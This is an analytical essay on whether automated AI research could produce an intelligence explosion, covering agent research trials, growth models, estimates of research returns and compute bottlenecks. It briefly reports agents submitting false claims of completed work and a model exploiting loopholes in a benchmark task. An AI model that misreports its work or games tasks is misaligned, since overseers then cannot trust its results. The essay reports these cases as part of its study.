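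Kirgis and colleagues tested research with no fixed target to beat. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days for each, $3,000 for running the model, and separate credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for a leading conference, giving one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

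The agent handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical fault by itself. It was much worse at deciding what to pursue. It began each project with ambitious hypotheses similar to the original authors', then dropped them within ten hours after weak tests on small datasets. In one project it had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. It finished both projects with more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent. Automated reviewers, including a copy of the agent, pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agent responded mostly by adding caveats. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

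Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. But the pattern matters because an agent that rejects good ideas after weak tests has to try many more ideas to find one that works, and it may never return to the ones it rejected.

False successes also add work, because someone has to check them. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on 15 open research problems, for 135 submissions. In 90 of them, the submitted paper did not match the code, and 68 contained false claims of completed work. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, received credit for 4 of the 15 problems (27%) under lenient grading that counted close attempts.

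Agents do better when a computer can score the result. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable 5 set a record for training a small image classifier quickly, and that it also exploited loopholes in the task. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, written by members of Kirgis's team for the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, expects quick progress on making existing systems faster and cheaper because a computer can score those results, but doubts that this will lead to explosive progress in general. Beyond small benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model called Luna from a fairly vague prompt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. OpenAI says this saved researchers several weeks, though producing a model to order is easier than inventing a more efficient way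 to train one.

The software gap is a gap in efficiency, so a computer should be able to score much of the search for better designs. But getting a score that matters at the frontier can take a great deal of compute.

### What an improvement costs on a small model

The NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, is a rare case where the cost of search has been measured. METR (2026), which evaluates AI agents, interviewed two frequent contributors and estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. METR then ran agents on the same problem to estimate the budget above which a person is better value than an agent. For the best agents, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, that budget was at most about $3,000. Two older models appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

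Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of these runs. METR thinks its set-up wasted computation, so the share could be lower. If the 70% to 90% figure is right, making ideas free would cut the total cost by only 10% to 30%, unless the ideas were also better and needed fewer experiments.

At $2,500 of labour per 1% improvement, a tenfold gain would take 229 steps and cost about $570,000. A trillionfold gain (12 OOMs) would take 2,749 steps and cost less than $7 million, which is far too cheap to be believable. The calculation assumes that the effort per improvement, which has been surprisingly stable on NanoGPT so far, would stay stable throughout. It also leaves out the cost of experiments and applies to a model that trains in under two minutes. METR notes that the value of a new pre-training method for a frontier model may not be clear until after millions of dollars of training.

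Agents have been good at carrying out known ideas more thoroughly. The system TTT-Discover made a piece of code used in the protein model AlphaFold over 15% faster than the best human versions, and the experts who had set the task said its strategy was similar to theirs but better executed. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* contrasts such gains with deeper improvements like Muon, a new training rule that people invented while working on NanoGPT. Muon alone cut the training time by 21%, and METR reports that it has since been widely adopted.

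### Many small tests or a few large ones

Suppose that an AI company can spend 10²⁹ FLOP a year on experiments, and that its full-scale training runs take 10²⁹ FLOP as well. It can divide the budget in very different ways:

| Size of each test | Tests per year | Gap to full scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 100 million | 8 OOMs |
| 10²³ FLOP | 1 million | 6 OOMs |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | 4 OOMs |
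| 10²⁷ FLOP | 100 | 2 OOMs |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 1 | none |

Even the smaller tests are large by academic standards. OpenRSI, a planned test of how well agents can develop models, lists 18,432 hours on an H100 chip for one run of its pre-training task, or about 7 × 10²² FLOP at the chip's peak rate of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second.

The number of design changes researchers can evaluate with 10,000 tests depends on whether the changes interact. If they are independent, researchers can test 10,000 changes one at a time and combine the ones that help. If the value of each change depends on all the others, researchers have to test every combination, and 10,000 tests are enough for only 13 yes-or-no choices.

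Researchers can also test many designs with little compute, then retest only the best with more. With 10²⁸ FLOP for each round, they could test ten million designs at 10²¹ FLOP each, retest the best million at 10²² each, and continue until one design is left at 10²⁸. The eight rounds would take 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is within the budget.

This works only if small tests rank designs correctly, and random noise is one reason they may not. If 10,000 changes all do nothing, and each test has a typical error of 1%, the best-looking change will still look like an improvement of almost 4%. Repeating the tests of the leading candidates solves this problem with fairly little compute, but it doesn't help if a change really works on a small model and fails on a large one.

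An Epoch AI essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, describing many software innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Conversely, the essay suggests that training on human ratings and training for step-by-step reasoning would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, although both became very important later.

Small tests can undervalue a design that improves more with scale. The transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and grew roughly as the 0.42 power of computation. If the same trend held for smaller runs, the two designs would have been equal at about 10¹³ FLOP, and anyone who compared them below that size would have rejected the transformer.

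Suppose, for example, that method A is 1.5 times as compute-efficient as the standard method at 10²¹ FLOP, but its efficiency relative to the standard falls by 7% with every tenfold increase in scale. Method B is 10% less efficient than the standard at 10²¹ FLOP, but its relative efficiency rises by 26% with every tenfold increase. A search at 10²¹ FLOP would keep A and discard B. At 10²⁹ FLOP, however, A would be about 16% less efficient than the standard method, and B would be more than five times as efficient.

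Testing each method at several sizes would reveal the two trends. Runs at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP together take only 11% more compute than the largest run alone. But researchers would have to measure the trends very precisely, because an error of 0.05 in the exponent changes the predicted gain by a factor of two when they extrapolate from 10²³ to 10²⁹ FLOP. A method that starts to work only above 10²³ FLOP would not show up in these runs.

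The time and compute needed to search for better designs depend heavily on where past gains came from, and the evidence conflicts. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in algorithms to the combined effect of many incremental changes, which small tests can find. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gain to two changes that matter more at larger scale: the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, and Chinchilla's better balance of model size and data. The other changes it measured contributed very little. But it did not test better data or post-training, which Epoch AI's essay describes as important sources of progress. Better data could explain why models improved over a year in which training compute grew little.

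Crossing 12 OOMs in steps of 10% would take 290 successes, or 29,000 tests if one in every 100 succeeded. At 10²³ FLOP per test, the whole search would use 3% of one annual budget of 10²⁹ FLOP. At 10²⁵ it would use about three budgets, and at 10²⁸ about 2,900. If only one test in 10,000 succeeded, which is quite possible near the ceiling, the search would use 100 times as much compute in each case. The largest total, about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, would still be more than six OOMs below Cotra's estimate for evolution.

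## From distance to time

Dividing 12 OOMs by a constant growth rate gave durations of 7 to 25 years. AI that does its own research would change that rate as it improved, so the duration depends on the speed of progress at every point along the way. Toby Ord gives the general formula in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Let A be the level of AI, measured for example by its training efficiency, and let f(A) be the rate at which A grows when it is at that level. The time needed to get from A₀ to a higher level A₁ is

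t = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to A₁.

The time for each small gain is its size divided by the speed at that point, and the integral adds up these times. Slow stretches therefore account for most of the total time. If AI improved tenfold every month for 11 months and then needed a decade for one more factor of ten, the 12 OOMs would take almost 11 years.

### A growth model of automated research

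To calculate a duration, forecasters need a formula for f. Forethought's growth model, by Davidson and Houlden, provides one. It starts when AI can do all the research work of an AI company. From then on the company's hardware stays fixed, and nobody pauses the process to check that it is safe. The model has three equations:

- dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)
- R = (b × L)^α × (c × C)^(1−α)
- L = d × S

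S is the level of software, R is research effort, L is cognitive labour and C is compute for experiments. The constants a, b, c and d set the starting speed. Because AI does the research, better software increases labour proportionally, which improves the software further.

The three exponents determine how strong this feedback is. Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling the effort less than doubles the pace (λ = 0.6 at the median). Improvements also get harder to find as software gets better (β = 0.25). Labour and experiments contribute equally to research effort (α = 0.5).

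With C fixed, these equations imply that each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden rewrite this using two quantities that are easier to estimate, p = λα and r = λα/β:

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(p(1/r − 1)).

If the amount of labour working in parallel suddenly doubles, the pace of progress doubles p times. If cumulative research effort doubles, software doubles r times. Progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1, and a larger p makes either change happen faster.

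*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, Forethought, 2025) uses a simple example to show why the threshold is r = 1. Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half, so progress speeds up. If it takes six, they need three months, so progress slows down. If it takes four, they need two months again, so the pace stays the same, which corresponds to r = 1.

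The model also needs a starting speed. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. In their equations, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace of software progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together these make progress 15 times faster. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers ranged from 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements. They assume software has recently doubled every three months, so at the median speedup the first doubling after automation takes 3/8 of a month, or 11 days.

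They then ran the model many times, drawing r from 0.4 to 3.6, p from 0.15 to 0.6, and the distance to the ceiling from 6 to 16 OOMs, their estimated range. AI made at least three years of progress within one year in 57% of the runs, and at least ten years of progress in 18%. They round these figures to 60% and 20%. A year of progress means a year at the recent overall pace. They attribute half of that pace to growing compute, so with compute fixed, three years of progress takes six years' worth of software improvements.

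The percentages depend on the input ranges. For example, progress initially speeds up if r starts above 1, which has a 58% chance simply because Davidson and Houlden spread their probability evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 0.4 and 3.6. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

### Where the estimates of r come from

Researchers can estimate r from history, by comparing how many times software efficiency doubled with how many times research effort doubled. Epoch AI did this for several fields in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). The central estimates below are the ones Eth and Davidson report:

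| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems such as 3-SAT | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

In computer chess, the field with the best data, the estimate is 0.83, which is below the threshold.

Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI extended the method to language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Their three central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% interval for language models, 1.1 to 3.2, is above 1, while the intervals for vision and reinforcement learning include 1.

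These results depend on a poor measure of research effort, the number of published papers in each field. The transformer, for example, uses a technique inspired by work in computer vision, which a count of language papers leaves out. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget since 2022. On a logarithmic scale, they put yearly growth at 1.1 for software efficiency, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff. If compute gets two thirds of the weight, r is 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85), or about 0.96. This measure also leaves out relevant work, because OpenAI benefits from research done elsewhere.

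Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 starts from the estimate for computer vision and goes through five adjustments:

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | r |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for computer vision | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable researchers | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
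| Researchers no longer get larger computers with untried possibilities | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Software moves closer to its ceiling before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 comes from two estimates of how long training efficiency took to double in image recognition. Epoch estimated nine months, while OpenAI, which held the level of performance fixed, found 16 months. Most of the other adjustments are judgements. They first nearly triple r and then bring it back to just above 1, so a moderate change to any of them could move r below the threshold of 1.

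Forecasts of acceleration differ for reasons besides a larger r. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress would become ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from one doubling every 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after 8.5 doublings, or only 2.6 OOMs.

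But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. With Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6 and the same r, the tenfold increase would take 37 months instead of 17. Historical data mainly constrain r, which is the ratio of λ to β in this calculation, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β.

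### How long 11 orders of magnitude would take

Eleven OOMs is the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range for the distance to the ceiling. As an illustration, take this as 36 doublings, with a first doubling of 3/8 of a month and p = 0.3. If r stays constant until software reaches the ceiling, the growth model gives these times:

| r | 36 doublings | 72 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 3.2 months | 3.3 months |
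| 1.2 | 7.8 months | 10.1 months |
| 1 | 13.5 months | 27 months |
| 0.6 | 31 years | 4,500 years |

When r is above 1, distance has little effect on the time needed. At an r of 1.2, going twice as far takes only about two months longer, and even an unlimited number of doublings would take 11 months. Distance matters far more when r is below 1, because later doublings take longer than one would expect from reasoning about an "explosion". At an r of 0.6, the 36th doubling takes more than 100 times as long as the first.

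The longer distance matters because it is unclear how many doublings 11 OOMs represents. Davidson and Houlden count an improvement as one doubling if it is as useful as running twice as many copies of an AI system. They judge that doubling training efficiency is worth about two such doublings, because it also makes the copies more capable. On that basis, 11 OOMs of training efficiency would be closer to 72 doublings than to 36.

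A constant r is implausible near the ceiling, where further research achieves nothing. The growth model therefore lowers r by the same amount after each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. With 36 doublings and a starting value of 1.2, the times become:

| Doublings completed | Remaining distance to the ceiling | Time since automation |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 260,000-fold | 7 months |
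| 27 | 512-fold | 22 months |
| 30 | 64-fold | 4.6 years |
| 33 | 8-fold | 33 years |
| 35 | 2-fold | 570 years |
| 36 | none | 9,200 years |

The last doubling alone takes about 8,600 years, and that figure is finite only because the calculation lowers r in steps. If r fell smoothly, f(A) would approach zero so quickly that the integral would be infinite, and software would never quite reach the ceiling. The time needed to approach the limit therefore depends on how close software must get. In this example, coming within a factor of 500 takes less than two years, while coming within a factor of two takes centuries.

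Nearly all of the fast progress in this example comes from the eightfold jump in pace when AI takes over the research. Later acceleration adds very little. The pace peaks after six doublings, when r has fallen to 1, and is then only 14% faster than just after the jump. About 23 doublings happen in the first year, equal to nearly six years of software progress at the old rate, or three years of overall progress. After about a year and a half, software improves more slowly than it did before automation.

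The steady decline in r is also an assumption. Davidson and Houlden say that returns could worsen much sooner, or stay near their current level until software is within one OOM of the ceiling. With the same gap and starting speed, all 36 doublings take eight months if r never falls and 9,200 years if it falls steadily.

### Generation time and retraining

The growth equations treat progress as continuous, as if every improvement immediately made the AI researchers better. In practice, a company has to design a new system, train it, test it and put it to work. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

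If the generation time has a minimum, AI cannot improve without limit in a finite time, however large each improvement is. That would require infinitely many rounds, each shorter than the last. Solomonoff described such a case in 1985, in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on in two years, then again in one year, then in six months, and so on, completing infinitely many doublings in four years. The rounds also have to get shorter quickly enough, because if the nth round took 1/n years, the total time would still grow without limit.

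Closing a finite gap takes at least the number of generations multiplied by the shortest possible generation time. Suppose each generation is ten times as efficient as the one before. At r = 2.4, the growth model covers 11 OOMs in about three months, so a new generation would have to arrive every nine days. Large training runs now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every generation needed a three-month run, the same 11 OOMs would take almost three years.

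Companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. In Eth and Davidson's example, a 30-fold gain makes training runs three times shorter and increases what each run can achieve tenfold. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an intelligence explosion, not prevent it.

Davidson and Houlden added this trade-off to their simulation by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. Each halving uses up one extra doubling of software. The change barely affected their results: 57% of runs still had at least three years of progress in one year. In the example with a constant r, 36 doublings would take 8.0 months instead of 7.8 at r = 1.2, and 3.7 months instead of 3.2 at r = 2.4. But this variant lets training time shrink indefinitely, so it doesn't test what happens if training time has a minimum.

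Ord considers a minimum generation time very likely. Some ways of improving AI take only seconds, such as rewriting the instructions and tools around a finished model, but he expects their gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Better pre-training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. He sketches an intelligence explosion in four phases. Human researchers first produce exponential growth, and the growth rate then rises as AI shortens the generation time. Once that time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again at a much higher rate, until it levels off near a ceiling.

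Adding more researchers can't remove every delay, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill point out that the growth equations don't limit how much research can happen in parallel, so they imply that a large enough workforce would make any amount of progress almost instantly. Economists developed these equations for economies where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested them on a workforce that grows by orders of magnitude.

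### Whether labour can replace experiments

Automation would provide far more research labour without providing more chips to run experiments on. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, enough labour can make up for any shortage of experimental compute. Economists describe weaker substitution with a formula such as

R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ).

When ρ is close to zero, this behaves like Davidson and Houlden's equation. When ρ is negative, a fixed amount of compute limits research effort no matter how much labour there is. The online essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers ρ = −0.2, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. With the equal weights above, the exact limit is 2⁵, or 32.

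A 30-fold speed-up would not last. Once extra labour stops helping, the effort available stays the same while each doubling gets harder to find. With β = 0.25, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before. If the first took three days, 18 doublings would take just under a year and all 36 would take about 22 years.

One reason to think ρ is closer to zero than −0.2 is that the ratio of compute to researchers has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit on progress. This argument is weaker if the scarce input is experiments close in size to the largest training runs, because their number has grown much less than total compute.

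Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure directly how well labour and compute substitute for each other in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour and compute looked like substitutes when they counted all experimental compute alike, but like strong complements when they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. The second result would make an intelligence explosion driven by software alone impossible.

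The disagreement is therefore mostly about how large an experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson argue that with better algorithms, each experiment needs less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. Chan and colleagues note that this doesn't help if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, because better algorithms increase what those runs can do by the same factor. Eth and Davidson also point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of its compute. But predicting how a known design will perform is easier than telling which of many new designs will work at full size. Research by Henry Josephson's team at the University of Chicago suggests that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

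Even moderate dependence on experiments could push r below 1. Ho and Whitfill estimate that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research budget on compute. If this share reflects how much compute contributes, and compute stops growing, only a third of the historical r remains. Their estimate of r for language models would fall from 1.9 to about 0.6, the value at which 36 doublings took 31 years instead of eight months.

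Davidson and Houlden reduced r for the same reason, but only by a quarter, from 4 to 3. They argue that growing compute had not given researchers more experiments at the largest scale, so losing that growth would matter less. If they had halved r at this step and kept their other adjustments, their median would be 0.8 instead of 1.2. If they had cut r by two thirds, their median would be 0.5.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call the existing estimates inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measure each team's progress. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

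### What AI companies measured in 2026

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic estimates AI completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. These figures don't measure how much faster research went. If the 26% refers to working time, and AI did that part instantly, people would still have to do the other 74%. The same staff could then do at most 1.35 times as much research, far short of the eightfold increase at the start of Davidson and Houlden's model.

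Chan and colleagues quote a Google statement that the company uses AI to some degree in almost all its work on code, technical design and research ideas. Such wide use is weak evidence that AI progress is speeding up, because AI's help may only make up for improvements getting harder to find.

OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows how much the company values coding AI, but compute is an input to research and doesn't measure how much progress the research makes.

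Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close such help is to producing an acceleration that sustains itself. They measure capability in points on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. Progress speeds up without more people or compute if

return to research × growth in research effort per point × 6.5 > 1,

where 6.5 is how strongly the index responds to better algorithms. They take the return to research as about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. One extra point must then raise research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

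Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual effect at 9% a point. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive in 2026, compared with little or no clear benefit in early 2025. The company's models gained 16 points over that time, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. The researchers think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but also that the effect of each point is increasing.

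The 15% threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9% figure. The best guess in Epoch's essay is that software efficiency grows 10-fold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples each year, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the reported gains would already exceed. But the threshold rises again if research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, as OpenAI's use of coding AI suggests it may be.

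## Why the estimates differ by so many orders of magnitude

Estimates of how far software can still improve run from 50-fold, at the bottom of *GATE*'s range, to 10¹⁶-fold, at the top of Forethought's. They differ partly because GATE counts only improvements within today's deep learning. But Forethought's range alone covers ten orders of magnitude, mainly because it comes from multiplying guesses.

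### How errors in a product combine

Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so when several guesses are multiplied together, their errors add up in orders of magnitude. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026), a critique of forecasts based on the brain, compares this to a random walk. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two in a random direction, their product is typically off by a factor of four to five. If all five errors point the same way, it is off by a factor of 32.

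The critique tests the method on the number of car dealerships in the United States. Dividing the hours Americans spend buying cars by the hours one dealership's staff can work gives about 6,000, but the true number is 60,000. The guess for staff size was probably too high and the guess for hours per sale too low, and both errors lowered the estimate.

The same arithmetic applies to Davidson and Houlden's seven gains beyond the brain. Suppose that each gain is equally likely to be anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale. A range w OOMs wide then has a variance of w²/12:

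| Gain | Width of range (OOMs) | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data for a brain of that size | 4 | 1.33 | 67% |
| Better-quality data | 2 | 0.33 | 17% |
| Freedom from biological constraints | 1.5 | 0.19 | 9% |
| Better learning rules | 1 | 0.08 | 4% |
| The other three together | 0.5 each | 0.06 | 3% |
| All seven, if independent | | 2.00 | 100% |

The midpoints add up to 9 OOMs. If the gains are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 1.4 OOMs and about an 83% chance of being between 7 and 11. If they all move together, the total is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 14 OOMs. The chance that it is between 7 and 11 then falls to 40%, and the chance that it is more than 13 rises from under 0.1% to 10%.

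The errors in these estimates are probably partly correlated. Davidson says he asked various people to guess the gains and had others review the results, and people who are too cautious about one gain are likely to be too cautious about the rest. If the correlation between every pair is 0.5, the standard deviation is 2.3 orders of magnitude.

These results don't support the range of 4 to 10 OOMs that Davidson and Houlden finally used. If the gains are independent, about a quarter of the probability is above 10 OOMs and only about 1% is below 6. Cutting the top of the range without changing the bottom moved its middle from 9 OOMs to 7.

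### The question of the brain's data

Two thirds of the variance comes from uncertainty about whether the brain learns from far too little data by the standard of language-model scaling laws. With the other six gains at their midpoints, the total is 6 OOMs if more data gives no gain, 7 if it gives a factor of 10, and 11 if it gives a factor of 100,000. Resolving this uncertainty would reduce the standard deviation from 1.4 to 0.8 OOMs.

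A comment on Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives a reason to expect a large gain from more data. An animal can double its data only by living twice as long or taking in twice as much information per second, and both are very hard for evolution to achieve. Brains may therefore be much larger than they would be if data were easier to get. But the scaling law also implies that an adult predicts worse than GPT-2, so it is a poor guide to how much a brain would gain. Experiments on how well very large models learn from scarce data could narrow the range of estimates before anyone builds a near-optimal AI.

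The gap between the brain and the first AI that can automate AI research is equally uncertain, at 2 to 6 orders of magnitude. When estimates include this gap, these two questions account for 80% of the variance in the distance to the ceiling.

### Errors that a wider range does not fix

The calculation takes the list of seven gains as given. If any two overlap, the total is too high, however wide the ranges are. For example, removing irrelevant material improves a dataset's quality, so the figure for quality may already include it. If it does, the total falls by 0.5 to 1 OOM. Better learning rules may also overlap with freedom from the brain's physical constraints. Davidson and Houlden lowered the top of their range partly because of such overlaps, but overlaps would lower the bottom too.

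Gains that nobody listed would raise the total. Davidson added better learning rules as a catch-all after a reviewer pointed out that fundamental improvements could exist outside the other six categories. He estimated a gain of 3- to 30-fold, which he has called especially ungrounded, and that range is very narrow for everything that nobody has thought of. If the upper end were three million-fold instead, the midpoint of the total would rise by 2.5 OOMs, and this one item would contribute about 60% of the variance. The brain's data is therefore the largest source of uncertainty only among the gains that people could describe well enough to quantify.

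A change of paradigm could produce an AI that can do something no amount of training would have taught the old kind. The efficiency gain would then be infinite, so it couldn't be measured in OOMs. Davidson and Houlden say their model leaves out both such a change and the possibility that the current approach stops working soon after full automation, so it underestimates the chance of extreme results in both directions.

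Ord points out that "the ceiling" can also mean several things. The best possible neural network may be far below the best possible algorithm on the same hardware. Training data may lack information about some subjects, particularly knowledge that people can't put into words, and progress may stall even earlier because of flaws in the AI that started it. Two forecasters who agree on the facts can therefore give very different distances to the ceiling.

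No technology of this kind has reached its ceiling, so forecasters can't check the range against past cases as they normally would. One reader of Davidson and Houlden's paper pointed out that transistor costs fell by about 8 orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, so 14 orders of magnitude may not be absurd. Davidson replied that transistors started far behind what evolution had produced, whereas these gains start from the brain. Chips haven't reached their limit either, so the example shows only that large gains are possible.

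### Intelligence has no agreed scale

Training efficiency is a definite quantity, but people who ask about the limits of intelligence usually care about what AI could do. Researchers don't agree on what to measure. Some count the range of tasks a system can perform, while François Chollet argues that intelligence is the ability to learn new tasks efficiently. Ord describes a second problem, which is that even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems from least to most intelligent, the ranking wouldn't show how far apart they are.

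Ord's example is chess, where players have Elo ratings based on their results against one another. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. If chess programs gain 50 points a year, their ratings rise linearly, but their odds against a fixed opponent multiply by 1.33 every year, which is exponential growth. Both descriptions fit the same games, and nothing about chess makes either the correct one.

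Whether performance has a ceiling can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose an AI system improves from failing one task in 10 to failing one in 1,000. Its success rate rises from 90% to 99.9%, close to the maximum of 100%. Its average number of tasks per failure rises by two OOMs and has no maximum. A claim that AI is "halfway to the limit" can therefore be true of the success rate, but it is meaningless for tasks per failure.

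METR's time horizon, a popular measure of progress, has a similar problem. It is the length of task that an AI system completes about half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Ord notes that it could become infinite while the system still lacked abilities that the tasks don't test, such as creativity. Cotra, who now works at METR, argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that a year-long software project is mostly a collection of shorter tasks, so a modest improvement in ability might suddenly let an AI system that can do all the pieces handle projects of any length. The measurements are also imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

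Effective compute avoids some of these problems because it measures what goes into a system. But as *GATE* acknowledges, it reduces all algorithmic progress to one number, even though the gains vary with scale. Ord adds that even unlimited effective compute might leave AI weak in areas where nobody has a reliable way to score its answers. Indexes that combine many benchmarks measure ability more directly, but their scales depend on a statistical model, and Epoch AI changed the model behind its index in November 2026.

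### Turning "smarter" into "more copies"

Davidson and Houlden's growth model converts every improvement into an equivalent number of extra copies of an AI system. The conversion is straightforward when an improvement lets the system run on less compute, but much harder when it makes the system more capable.

Small machine-learning experiments suggested that doubling training efficiency is as useful as about 1.7 doublings in the number of AI copies, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2. With their other adjustments unchanged, 1.7 would put the returns to software research at about 1, the threshold for acceleration, while 2.5 would put them at 1.5 or more.

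Small differences in the conversion from compute to research speed also compound over many orders of magnitude. Davidson calculates that, under his assumptions, research goes four times as fast for every tenfold increase in effective training compute. A second calculation, based on a survey of AI researchers and an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, gave 2.2 times. Over 11 orders of magnitude, the first figure multiplies the speed of research by about 4 million and the second by about 6,000, so the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 700 even with the same ceiling.

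The conversion may also fail for very capable systems, because perhaps no number of average researchers can replace one genius. Davidson agrees that the conversion is unrealistic if one takes the copies literally. The model also assumes that extra copies are always useful, and he hopes that the two errors roughly cancel. No one can test this, because there is no data on researchers far more capable than people.

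Davidson and Houlden also quote a more concrete estimate by Greenblatt. A millionfold increase in effective compute might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast. Each copy's lead over the best human expert would be about three times that expert's lead over a median expert. This last comparison still needs a scale for measuring the leads.

### The dispute over false precision

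One critic of Davidson and Houlden's estimate objected that they had given no argument for its range. The critic asked why better data could make learning 300 times as efficient, but not 3,000 or 3 million times. Physical limits such as Landauer's barely constrain the answer. The critic also worried that 40 pages of equations and simulations would lead casual readers to overestimate how much evidence there was. Another critic compared the exercise to calculating a square's area to ten digits when its side is known only to within 10%.

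Davidson answered that the model is only four lines of code, and that most of the paper is spent estimating the inputs from several angles. He thought explicit numbers make the reasoning easier to check and let others substitute their own. He also accepted that the true uncertainty about the ceiling is far larger than the range used in the simulation, and that a wider range would be reasonable, as Lukas Finnveden had argued. He removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of how big the explosion would be.

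He then reran the simulation with an upper limit of 16 orders of magnitude beyond the brain instead of 10. The chance of at least three years of progress within one year barely changed. The chance of at least ten years rose from about 15% to about 25%, and the chance of more than 15 years of progress within four months rose from almost zero to about 10%.

The rerun supports Davidson's case for explicit numbers, because it showed which conclusions depend on the ceiling, and a verbal guess could not have done that. Explicit numbers also let a reader check the arithmetic and find that the upper ends add up to 14 orders of magnitude, not 12. But the critic is right about the range itself, because nothing in the paper rules out a much higher ceiling, and the most dramatic scenarios are the ones that depend on the ceiling.

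### How the 2020 forecast has fared

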